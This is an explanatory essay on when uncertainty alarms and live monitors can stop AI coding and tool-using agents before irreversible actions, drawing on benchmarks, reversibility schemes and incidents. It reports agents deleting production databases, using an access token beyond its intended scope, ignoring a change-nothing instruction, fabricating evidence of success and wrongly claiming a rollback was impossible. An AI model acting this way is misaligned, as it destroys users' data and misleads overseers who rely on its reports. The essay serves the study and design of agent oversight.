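# Timely and late warnings: judging uncertainty alarms against an AI agent's irreversible actions

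## What is a warning, and when is it given?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it change things outside the conversation, for example by running a command, editing a database or sending an email. An uncertainty alarm warns that such an agent is probably making a mistake, based on some measure of how unsure the model is. People can usually repair an agent's mistakes afterwards, but a few actions can't be undone. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's own model, Claude, judged 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Even an accurate warning about such an action is of little use unless it comes in time to stop it.

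OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the loop that agents work in. The developer's application sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is text that names a tool and its inputs. The application runs the tool and sends the output back, and the model either makes another call or gives its final answer.

A *step* is one action together with the observation that comes back. A *trajectory*, or run, is the full record of steps on one task. While the agent is still working, only the first part of that record exists, called the *prefix*. A live alarm can use only the prefix, while a researcher with a finished log can also see how the run ended. This difference is easy to overlook when reading results.

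### Mistaking one table for another

In an invented example, a company keeps its customer records in a live table and has a partial copy for trial runs. It asks an agent to find duplicate customers in the copy, merge their records into a new table, delete the copy, and email the affected customers. The job takes 12 steps. At step 3 the agent opens the live table and mistakes it for the copy. At step 8 it deletes the live table, which has no backup. At step 9 it sends the emails.

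*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. It's my fault"; Antipov, 2026) describes a coding agent running on Claude Opus 5 that confused a production environment with a test one and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of the data.

Such confusion is possible because an agent never sees a database directly. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) includes this limit in its definition of an agent, which can read the whole log of its interactions but learns about the database only through what its tool calls return. The agent has to infer whether a table is the live one, perhaps from a name or a row count.

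When the agent deletes the table at step 8, it implicitly predicts that the deletion will do no harm. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes many current agents as largely reactive, going from observation to action without any explicit account of what the action will do. Other systems make the prediction explicit with a *world model*, which takes the current state and a candidate action and predicts what the environment will return. The Qwen Team trained one such model, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), on more than 10 million recorded interactions. In one example, an agent runs a Python script and the world model predicts the full error message, including the fact that the script runs out of memory. *R-WoM* (2025) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer, where trial and error is often impractical. Its world model simulates several steps ahead for each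 candidate action, and the agent takes the action with the best estimated result.

These predictions can fail in at least two ways. The model may be wrong about what an action does, or it may be right about that but wrong about the state it is starting from. The customer-records agent makes the second mistake. Deleting a partial copy would be harmless, but the table isn't the copy, so a better grasp of what commands do wouldn't help much. Li and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 99% for single-step predictions in some tidy text environments, but a model that predicts the effects of actions well can still get the outcome wrong if it mistakes the starting state. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) treats misidentifying the state as a separate failure from preferring a bad outcome and from acting against the information at hand.

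Simulating the deletion first might not help either. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that, on questions about images, agents tended to use a world model to confirm a guess they had already made. When the guess was wrong, the simulation could still plausibly support it, which made the error harder to correct. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that a system that picks the action with the best predicted outcome can favour actions whose outcomes the model is too optimistic about. An agent that simulated step 8 from its belief at step 3 would probably predict that the deletion would be harmless.

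### Measuring how unsure the model is

An *uncertainty signal* is a number, computed at each step, that should be high when the agent is likely to be wrong. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) sorts existing methods into verbalized, probability-based and sampling-based.

The verbalized kind is stated confidence. The model is prompted to give a figure along with its answer, say 90%, and the remaining 10% is the uncertainty. This works with any model and takes almost no extra compute, but it has little theory behind it. Oh and colleagues also argue that the figures become inflated and unreliable as the agent's record of past steps grows.

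A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token before choosing one. Low probabilities for the chosen tokens, or probability spread over many alternatives, count as uncertainty. The model computes these probabilities anyway, but the providers of most frontier models don't consistently release them. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out another problem in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning, so a model can look unsure of its answer when only the phrasing is uncertain.

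Sampling-based methods ask the model for the same next action several times and measure how much the answers differ. For ordinary questions, comparing the meanings of the answers avoids mistaking differences in phrasing for disagreement. This is harder for actions because, as Lin and colleagues note, whether two actions are equivalent depends on what they do in that particular task. Two delete commands that differ by only one word in the table's name can delete different tables. Repeated sampling also multiplies the computation needed for every step, and Oh and colleagues consider it infeasible for long runs.

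These methods usually measure doubt about the answer or the action, but the same techniques can measure doubt about the result, which is what matters at step 8. *MLE-World* (2026) does this for machine-learning experiments. Before anyone runs a program, a model predicts the outcome, including the type of any error, and the token probabilities of the possible outcomes give a confidence score.

None of these signals detects error itself. An agent that is convinced that the live table is the copy may state 95% confidence, assign high token probabilities to its delete command, and produce the same command ten times out of ten. Conversely, Oh and colleagues point out that a step with several equally good actions looks uncertain even when the agent knows what it's doing.

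### From a number to an alarm

The alarm occurs when the signal first crosses a threshold. A lower threshold gives earlier alarms and more of them, including on runs that were going fine.

Suppose three runs failed and four succeeded, and each run's score is the highest uncertainty it reached. The failures score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The successes score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm fires on two of the three failures, so *recall* is 67%. It also fires on one of the four successes, so the *false-alarm rate* is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm but cuts recall to 33%.

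When researchers want one figure that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, they usually report *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. The three failures and four successes above form 12 pairs. The failure at 0.9 scores higher than all four successes, and the failures at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than three, so the failure has the higher score in 10 of the 12 pairs and the AUROC is 0.83. An uninformative signal would have an AUROC of 0.5.

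Real signals can do much worse than this. Oh and colleagues tested token probabilities and stated confidence on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. With GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 as the agents (neither is a current frontier model), AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. Each score was an average of the uncertainty over a whole run, so it was available only after the run ended.

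Recall, false-alarm rate and AUROC, as defined here, do not depend on when uncertainty rises during a run. A run can reach its highest uncertainty at the last step and still count as a success for the signal.

### Proposal, execution, observation

Timing matters even within a single step, which has three moments. *Proposal* is when the model returns the tool call, and the action is still only text. *Execution* is when the application runs the tool. *Observation* is when the model receives the output.

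Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the manual for attaching custom checks to the coding agent Claude Code, explains that a check that runs before a tool call can block the call, but one that runs afterwards can't, because "the tool already ran". The later check can still pass a message to the model or halt the agent before its next action. This may prevent further damage, but it doesn't undo the action just taken.

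The notation in research papers can obscure this distinction. Lin and colleagues write the confidence at step $t$ as $c(a_t, h_{t-1})$, where $a_t$ is the action and $h_{t-1}$ is the history up to the previous step. A system can compute this score when the agent proposes the action. The formula $c(a_t, h_t)$ looks nearly the same, but $h_t$ includes the action's result, so a system can compute that score only after execution. "The uncertainty at step 8" could mean either score, and if step 8 is a deletion, only the first is available in time to prevent it.

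A signal given when the agent proposes an action must also arrive before the application carries it out. By default, a Claude Code check that exceeds its time limit doesn't block the call, though developers can change this setting. A slow uncertainty estimate, such as one that needs ten samples, could therefore arrive too late to stop the action. Waiting for a person to react is slower still. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that average rate, an owner who saw a warning at the first file and took a minute to stop the agent would have lost about 28,000 files.

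### The customer-records run, step by step

Here is the invented run in full, with the agent's uncertainty at the moment it proposes each action.

| Step | Action | Uncertainty at proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the tables in the database | 0.12 |
| 2 | Reads the rules for merging records | 0.15 |
| 3 | Opens the live table, taking it for the copy | 0.31 |
| 4 | Searches it for duplicates | 0.28 |
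| 5 | Groups the matching records | 0.35 |
| 6 | Writes the merged records to a new table | 0.42 |
| 7 | Checks a sample of the merged records | 0.55 |
| 8 | Deletes the live table | 0.58 |
| 9 | Emails the customers concerned | 0.81 |
| 10 | Looks up those customers' orders | 0.77 |
| 11 | Repeats the lookup | 0.70 |
| 12 | Reports that the task is finished | 0.74 |

The new table holds only the merged duplicates, so every other customer's record disappears at step 8.

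At step 3, where the agent makes its mistake, uncertainty rises to 0.31 and then falls slightly. A threshold low enough to catch the mistake would probably also raise the alarm on many healthy runs. A threshold of 0.5 raises the alarm at step 7, before the agent proposes the deletion. A threshold of 0.6 allows the deletion, when uncertainty is 0.58, and raises the alarm at step 9.

The signal may have jumped to 0.81 partly because the prefix by step 9 includes the result of the deletion. That result might, for instance, report far more rows than a partial copy should hold, which would make the damage visible. The alarm still comes in time to stop the emails, which the agent has only proposed, but too late to save the table.

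Someone had to set the threshold before the run, without the hindsight that makes 0.5 look obvious, and the lower setting may well have interrupted more runs that were going fine. In an ordinary tally, both thresholds count as successes here because the run failed and an alarm fired, so recall goes up either way. Recall records that the detector with the 0.6 threshold flagged the bad run, but not whether it caught the error.

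## Which actions cannot be undone?

In the customer-records run, an alarm has a hard deadline for only two steps, the deletion at step 8 and the emails at step 9. Nearly all the other steps only read data, and anyone with access could drop the table created at step 6. Finding the deadlines in a real run requires sorting actions this way in advance, including actions the agent may never take.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions by how hard they are to undo when a user changes the instructions halfway through a run. A read-only action leaves nothing to undo. A reversible action has an exact inverse that is usually easy to carry out, such as deleting a file the agent has just created. A compensable action has only an imperfect remedy, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. An irreversible action has no remedy, or only a prohibitively expensive one. The paper's examples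 are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup. A better model can't make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five levels, including one for damage that only another person or an outside process can repair. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also uses five, but they cover only actions that change something. The three schemes correspond roughly as follows.

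| Kind of action | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Idempotent | R0, no effect | No label needed |
| Exactly invertible | Reversible | R1, restorable | T1, another tool is the exact inverse |
| Reversible within a limit | No separate class | Optional note of an undo window | T2, reversible while a stated condition holds |
| Compensable at a loss | Compensable | R2, compensable | T3, compensable |
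| Recoverable with outside help | No separate class | R3, hard to recover | No separate class |
| Irreversible | Irreversible | R4, irreversible | T4, uses up a resource; T5, acts on the outside world |

None of the schemes has a class specifically for actions that can be undone only until a deadline, although these matter a lot for alarms because the deadline falls after the call. T2 comes closest, since a labeler could presumably make "less than 48 hours since the call" the condition.

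The schemes also classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. The other two schemes treat outbound messages as irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi do so even if the sender can delete the stored copy. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of customers' home addresses. The stricter label seems safer for setting an alarm's deadline, though it leads to more interruptions.

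### The same call, with and without a way back

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists payments, deletions and messages as examples of irreversible actions. That is a reasonable first guess, but a tool's name alone isn't enough to tell whether an action can be undone. A deleted table can be restored in a little time if it has a current backup, but without one the data is lost for good.

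A payment can go from reversible to irreversible as time passes. If a bank lets customers cancel a transfer for 30 minutes, the payment is reversible during that time. Later, the sender may still get the money back, perhaps minus a fee, if the recipient agrees to return it, but if the recipient has disappeared, the payment is irreversible. Disclosure has no such cancellation period. If an agent publishes a confidential file, its owner can take the file down, but the people who read it still know what it said.

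Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. A backup meets only the first condition.

The experiments also show that undoing an action can itself do damage. In one test, an agent edited a file, someone else then edited a different paragraph, and the researchers restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four test files, this brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later work, but when both edits touched the same line, the merge stopped without undoing anything. An action can therefore become harder to undo as other people build on the result, even if the agent does nothing more.

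They also closed browser tabs that held unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored a draft in a rich-text editor. These were small tests on artificial data, and the browsers ran in different configurations, so the choice of browser may not explain the difference. The tests still show that no single label for "close tab" is right in every case.

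### How POLAR searches for an inverse

Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, tries to determine from the situation whether an action can be undone. Before an agent makes a call that would change something, POLAR looks for a sequence of further calls that would undo the change. It uses a handwritten list of which tools can undo which, and a snapshot of the current state, which it rebuilds at every turn from the database and the agent's executed calls.

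1. POLAR goes through the proposed calls, starting with the last, and looks up the ways to undo each one.
2. It checks any conditions against the snapshot and ignores list entries that no human has approved. If a call has only T4 or T5 entries, the search stops and reports that call as the obstacle.
3. It combines the remaining options into candidate undo sequences.
4. It scores every step of each sequence from 0 to 1, and the lowest step score becomes the score of the sequence.
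5. It keeps sequences that score at least 0.80 and picks the one with the smallest total loss. If none qualifies, it blocks the call.

The step scores depend on the tier. A T1 step scores $w$, the list author's confidence in the entry. A T2 step scores $w$ if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A T3 step scores $w(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$, where $w_{\text{loss}}$ represents what the remedy fails to recover. T4 and T5 score 0. For an undo sequence $\pi$ made up of steps $u$, the score is

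$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

Suppose an airline agent proposes to change the baggage on a reservation and then move the passenger to another flight. The weights in this example are invented. The baggage change is T2 with a confidence of 0.99, and its condition holds. The flight change is T3, with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 for the fare difference, so it scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. POLAR takes the lower score, 0.855, and lets the calls through. If the agent also proposes to email the passenger a certificate, which is T5, the minimum drops to 0. If POLAR averaged the scores instead, nine perfectly reversible steps and one irreversible step would score 0.9 and pass.

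POLAR never runs the undo sequence, so a high score is only a hypothesis that recovery would work. A low score doesn't prove that an action is irreversible either. Of 1,745 blocked decisions, 52% were blocked because the search found no complete undo sequence, which may just mean that nobody had written one down.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench with six fairly small or older models in three domains. Task scores rose in 8 of the 18 model-domain combinations. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks, but scores often fell on retail tasks, where POLAR blocked returns and exchanges that the customer may well have wanted. Even the airline gains might have little to do with reversibility. The airline domain has no T1 entries, and when the researchers restricted the list to T1 entries, POLAR refused almost every change. The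 model they tested gained 0.087 that way and 0.080 with the full list, so refusing almost every change did about as well as the search. The task score also doesn't measure prevented harm.

Reversibility and uncertainty are separate, and an alarm system could use both. Kang and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, running the search only when an uncertainty signal is high. This would avoid some needless blocks, but it would also skip the search whenever the agent is confidently wrong.

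### Who supplies the labels?

POLAR requires a person to label every tool that can change something, and mistakes in those labels can directly cause wrong decisions. For example, if the person records a way to undo an action but omits its irreversible side effect, POLAR can approve a call it should block.

Another option is to use labels that come with the tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a tool's provider attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi report that, under the MCP specification, developers should not trust these hints unless they trust the source. A careless or malicious provider can label a destructive tool as harmless.

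Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints on 481 tools with their own draft labels and found that the two differed for 118. In 33 of those cases the hint implied a less serious class than the label did, and ten tools that they had labelled irreversible carried a read-only hint. It isn't clear whether the hints or the labels were right. One of the two researchers later reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and agreed with the draft label on only 75. The AI also made mistakes, such as proposing a read-only rating for a browser search tool because it missed an option that writes the results to a file.

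Even a correct label can fail if the agent applies it to the wrong object, as the customer-records agent does at step 8. A check on that step has to use the table itself rather than the agent's description of it.

### Deadlines before and after the visible event

Suppose that at step 8 the customer-records agent schedules a job to delete the table at midnight instead of deleting it immediately. If an administrator can cancel the job, an alarm at 11 p.m. may still be in time. If nobody available can reach the system that holds the job, the alarm had to come before the agent scheduled it. Handing the deletion to a second agent raises the same problem, because stopping the first agent no longer stops the deletion.

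In robotics, an *inevitable collision state* is one in which no crash has happened yet, but every action available to the robot leads to one. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If a wall is 30 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car will hit it in about two seconds even under full braking. An alarm at that point comes before the crash but too late to prevent it, although braking would soften the impact. To prevent the crash, the alarm had to come when the car was more than 40 metres from the wall, so that the driver had time to react before braking.

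Whether a software action can be undone depends on who is trying to undo it. An agent may be unable to cancel a job scheduled for midnight, while an administrator can. Taking an irreversible action is also different from losing any chance to complete the task, since a run that can no longer succeed may harm nobody.

An undo window moves the deadline for a warning to some time after the call. In one case from April 2026, whether the same deletion had an undo window depended on how the request was sent.

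### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, doing a routine task in a staging environment (a separate setup for testing). It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system required no confirmation. Nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups stored in the same volume.

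The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact may not reflect what led to the action. If this one is accurate, the agent made much the same mistake as the agent in the customer-records run.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but this was too late to undo the deletion because the agent had sent it through Railway's programming interface. Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that deletions sent this way ran at once and could not be undone, while the same deletion made through the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. A warning about the agent's request therefore had to come before the request ran. If the agent had used the dashboard, Crane's alert would have left almost two days to undo the deletion.

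Even the immediate deletion turned out to be recoverable, though not by the customer. More than 30 hours afterwards, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway restored the data 30 minutes after its chief executive and Crane got in touch, and quotes the chief executive as saying that the company keeps disaster backups as well as users' own. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of the recovery, dated 27 April. Earlier in April, another customer, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, deleted the wrong volume with the same kind of request, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent.

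On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, the PocketOS deletion probably belongs in R3, because recovery needed another company's help. But that is a poor reason to set a later deadline, since nobody at PocketOS could count on that help. The recovery also didn't undo everything. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Railway has since given deletions through its programming interface the same 48-hour window, which makes the deadline two days later but doesn't make any alarm faster.

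In an earlier deletion, the agent made the opposite error about reversibility. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction to change nothing. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback function that covered database changes. An agent's claim that its action can or can't be undone is therefore weak evidence.

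### Charging for risk at the boundary

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) uses the irreversible boundary to decide when an agent may act. Its agents create sub-agents, or branches, which can create more branches. Most branches only explore options inside a sandbox, where outside controls make the harm in question impossible. *Progressive Risk Vesting* gives the whole run one risk budget and draws on it only when a branch receives permission to cross the boundary. For example, drafting a bank transfer uses none of the budget, but executing it uses some.

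Wang's simulation, which involved no real agents, set a budget of 0.05 and a charge of 0.01 per branch. A system that charged for every new branch could create only five. Charging at the boundary instead let the system compare 14 candidates and use budget only for the one it chose, which raised the average value of the result from 0.697 to 0.737 after computing costs.

If each charge is at least the true probability that the approved action causes a catastrophe, the scheme guarantees that the probability of any catastrophe in the run stays within the total budget, even if the branches' failures are related. Setting the charges is hard because the branches sent for approval may be riskier than average. Suppose half the branches carry no risk and the other half carry 2%, for an average of 1%. If the system tends to send the riskier half for approval, a charge of 1% is only half the risk those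 branches carry. An uncertainty score can't serve as the charge either, unless someone has checked it against the requests that reach approval.

Wang counts handing over a dangerous capability as crossing the boundary, even if the branch hasn't used it. The handover can come well before an alarm's deadline, because a person can still block a deletion after the agent gains the power to delete. By this definition, the PocketOS agent was never in a sandbox, since a file it could read contained a token that could delete the production database.

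## When is a failing run past rescue?

An alarm in a failing run can have two deadlines, the irreversible action and the point after which the agent can no longer finish its task. A run can have either one without the other.

### Damage without failure, and failure without damage

In the customer-records run, nobody can undo the deletion at step 8, but the partial copy still exists. An agent that noticed its mistake could still do the job on the right table. A test that checked only the merged records might then pass, even though the live table would still be gone.

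*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this combination in coding agents. Each of its 150 tasks has one test for the task and another for a particular harm. In one task, the agent had to write a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the text twice. The agent's script emptied the source file after copying it, so that a second run would have nothing to add. The combined file was correct, so the agent passed the task test, but the harm test detected the emptied source file.

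A nearly perfect task score doesn't rule out damage. Agents running on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but they completed the task and caused the harm in 58.2% of all cases, and completed it safely in only 37.0%. These figures don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues built the benchmark from tasks that weaker agents had already completed while causing harm. Some of the harms are also repairable. For example, the emptied file's text survives in the combined file.

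*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that could not be repaired. An agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long experiment, so weeks of computation were lost. The benchmark still scored the run as solved.

In tests of coding agents, failures that cause no lasting damage are probably more common than failures that do. An agent that misdiagnoses a bug and submits a useless patch has failed, but a developer can reject the patch. An alarm during such a run can still save time and money.

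### Reading failed runs backwards

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how command-line coding agents fail. They tested seven models in each of three scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) on the same 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs done in a terminal. Of 1,794 complete runs, 1,184 failed, and pass rates for the 21 combinations of model and scaffold ranged from 19% to 45%. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer current.

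The annotators labeled up to three steps in each failed run. The *decisive error* is the one that determined the failure. It needn't be the agent's first error. *Lock-in* is the point after which the annotators saw no correct recovery in the rest of the run. The *first observable sign* is the first outward evidence of trouble, such as an error message.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each failed run in full and settled every label. They agreed closely on the three steps, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. But both started from the same draft, which may have increased their agreement.

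In one of these runs, the agent tried at step 2 to move into a code repository. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it was committed to building a website in the wrong directory, and the annotators marked that step as the point of lock-in. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program Git reported that the directory wasn't a repository. The customer-records agent makes a similar error when it mistakes the live table for the copy. Zhao and colleagues attribute 30.7% of decisive errors to a false premise of this kind, more than to any other cause.

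Across all the failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7 and the median lock-in at about step 12. Among the runs that showed a sign, the median first sign came at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median repair window was only one step, even though the median error and the median lock-in were about five steps apart. Three invented runs show how this can happen.

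| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Repair window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 1 | Step 12 | 11 steps |
| B | Step 7 | Step 8 | 1 step |
| C | Step 20 | Step 21 | 1 step |
| **Median** | **Step 7** | **Step 12** | **1 step** |

The median error comes from run B and the median lock-in from run A, so the difference between them isn't the window of any run. Zhao and colleagues report a delay of about ten steps between the decisive error and the first sign, but this figure has the same problem because they get it by comparing two medians.

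The window between the error and lock-in also varied a lot. In 39.1% of failed runs, both came at the same step, so an alarm raised after that step would have been too late, though checking the proposed action before it ran might still have helped. In another 43.9%, the window was three steps or more, and in 239 runs it was more than ten.

These windows may be too short because the annotators saw only one ending for each run. Suppose an agent makes an error that leaves it a 40% chance of finishing the task. About six in ten such runs will fail. An annotator who reads one of those failures sees no recovery after the error and may mark lock-in at that point, although the agent still had a reasonable chance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the runs "empirically unrecoverable", meaning only that they observed no recovery.

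Most errors don't look fatal when they happen, and agents recover from many of them. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error. Including failed runs, about 1,620 runs had an error, and about 27% of those succeeded. Rahman and colleagues found a similar rate, with agents solving the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake, although most of their runs also come from Terminal-Bench. Even an alarm that detected errors perfectly would therefore interrupt many runs that would have recovered on their own.

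Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts took 12. Agents in successful runs were also more likely to respond to an error signal (92%, against 37% in failed runs). Part of that difference may be because Zhao and colleagues looked at failed runs only up to lock-in, which left those agents less time to respond.

After lock-in, only 18% of the failed runs ended quickly. In another 24%, the agent mostly tried to repair the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, usually at or after lock-in. An alarm after lock-in can therefore still save computation and warn the user not to trust the agent's final report, even if it can't rescue the task.

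### A live monitor with no head start

The annotators knew how each run ended, so Zhao and colleagues also tested what a live monitor could detect. They took 2,659 prefixes from 300 failed and 300 successful runs and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge, from each prefix alone, whether the run had already passed lock-in.

The monitor was right 82% of the time when it flagged a prefix, but it missed most failures. Its recall was 18.2% with only the task's name as input and 28.8% with the task's main requirements added. The requirements helped most where the agent had ignored one of them, raising recall from 3% to 22%. This makes sense, because a monitor can't detect a broken rule that it wasn't given. Failures caused by the environment, such as a blocked download, are easier to detect from the agent's behaviour, and recall for them rose only from 38% to 42%.

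The monitor's median lead time before lock-in was zero. Depending on the information it had, it flagged between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before lock-in. For most of the failures it caught, the alarm came when the annotators already considered the task lost.

Part of this result comes from the test's design. The monitor's task was to detect whether lock-in had already happened, so a flag one step early counted as a mistake. A monitor tasked with predicting failure might warn sooner, though probably with more false alarms than the 2–3% that this one raised on early prefixes of successful runs. The 82% precision also depends on half of the runs having failed. If failures were rarer, a larger share of the flags would be false.

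### Restarting the agent from its own past

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) examine more than one possible ending to a run. Language models choose their output partly at random, so the same agent can continue the same prefix (the steps taken so far) in different ways. If researchers rebuild the situation after step 10, restart the agent 20 times, and see 5 successes, the agent's chance of success at that point is about 25%.

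They call this chance the *prefix value*:

$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid h_t,\ \text{this agent},\ B - t \text{ steps left}].$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to and including step $t$, and $B$ is the total budget of 100 steps. The restarted agent continues the run with no hint that anything is wrong.

The main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, to fix bugs in real software projects from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It attempted each of 150 tasks eight times. Shen and colleagues studied failures only on the 21 tasks that it solved between two and six times. If an agent never solves a task, its chance of success is close to zero from the start, so no later step can lower it much. The final set had 47 failed runs.

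The drop at a step is the chance lost there:

$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t).$$

A failed run ends with a value of zero, so its drops in value add up to its initial chance of success. The step with the largest drop is the measured counterpart of a decisive error.

The *point of no return* is the first step from which the upper confidence bound on $V$ stays at or below 0.15. The bound matters because a few failed restarts could be bad luck. With no successes in $n$ restarts, the one-sided 95% bound is

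$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.645.$$

If all eight restarts fail, the upper bound on the agent's chance of success is 0.25, which is above the 0.15 threshold. If all 24 restarts fail, the bound is 0.10, but a single success among the 24 would push it above 0.15. A certified point of no return therefore means that the agent's chance of success is probably below 15%, not that it is zero.

Here are four points from one run, in which the agent had to fix a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. The upper bounds come from the general form of the same formula.

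| Step | What the agent did | Successful restarts | Estimated $V$ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Read the code for SubFigure | 9 of 32 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 6 | Searched for a different class, GridSpec | 0 of 32 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 17 | Stated its wrong diagnosis in full | 1 of 16 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 49 | Ran a test, which passed | 0 of 16 | 0 | 0.14 |

The search at step 6 was harmless in itself, but the agent made it because it had settled on the wrong cause of the bug. The agent's chance of success fell from 28% to roughly zero at that step, which Shen and colleagues identify as both the largest drop and the point of no return. The agent didn't edit a file until step 23, and the first explicit failure signal came at step 31. An alarm that waited for that signal would have come 25 steps after the task was almost certainly lost.

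Step 17 doesn't quite fit, because one restart succeeded and the bound there is above 0.15. By definition, the bound should stay low for the rest of the run, but the search returns the earliest point that passes, even if later points fail. In one run on the documentation tool Sphinx, the certified point of no return is step 76, yet all eight restarts from step 96 succeeded. The agent had apparently got back to a nearly finished solution, then lost it in the last few steps.

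### How long between the largest drop and no return?

Over the 47 runs, the median gap from the largest drop to the point of no return was six steps. The two fell on the same step in 11 runs, and the gap was about 30 steps or more in a quarter of runs. In four runs, including the Sphinx one, the certified point of no return came before the largest drop, which is another reason not to take that point too literally.

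The median combines two kinds of failure. In 17 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the total loss, and the point of no return typically followed two steps later, so a warning has to be almost immediate. The other 30 runs lost their chance gradually, with a median gap of 13 steps. They left more time for a warning, but it is harder to say what an alarm should have detected, since no single step caused most of the loss.

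The agent was only reading at 81% of the steps with the largest drop, close to the share of reads among all steps (75%). In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came no later than the agent's first edit. So these tasks were mostly lost before the agent had changed anything that might need undoing, and a deadline based on risky actions would have come too late.

Shen and colleagues also had four language models read the finished runs and mark the first mistake in each. Of their 162 labels, 43 fell after the point of no return. A human reader did no better on a subset of 30 runs, where 10 of 23 labels came too late. An alarm that fired exactly at these late labels would score as perfectly accurate, but by then the agent would have almost no chance of recovering on its own. This is some reason to doubt labels made in hindsight, including those in *Failure as a Process*, although its annotators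 were looking for the decisive error, not the first mistake.

### Does restarting help?

If an agent's chance of success has fallen sharply, it may be better to abandon the run and start again. Shen and colleagues define the *restart point* as the first step at which a fresh run, with only the remaining budget, has a chance of success at least 0.10 higher than continuing. Thirty of the 47 runs had a restart point.

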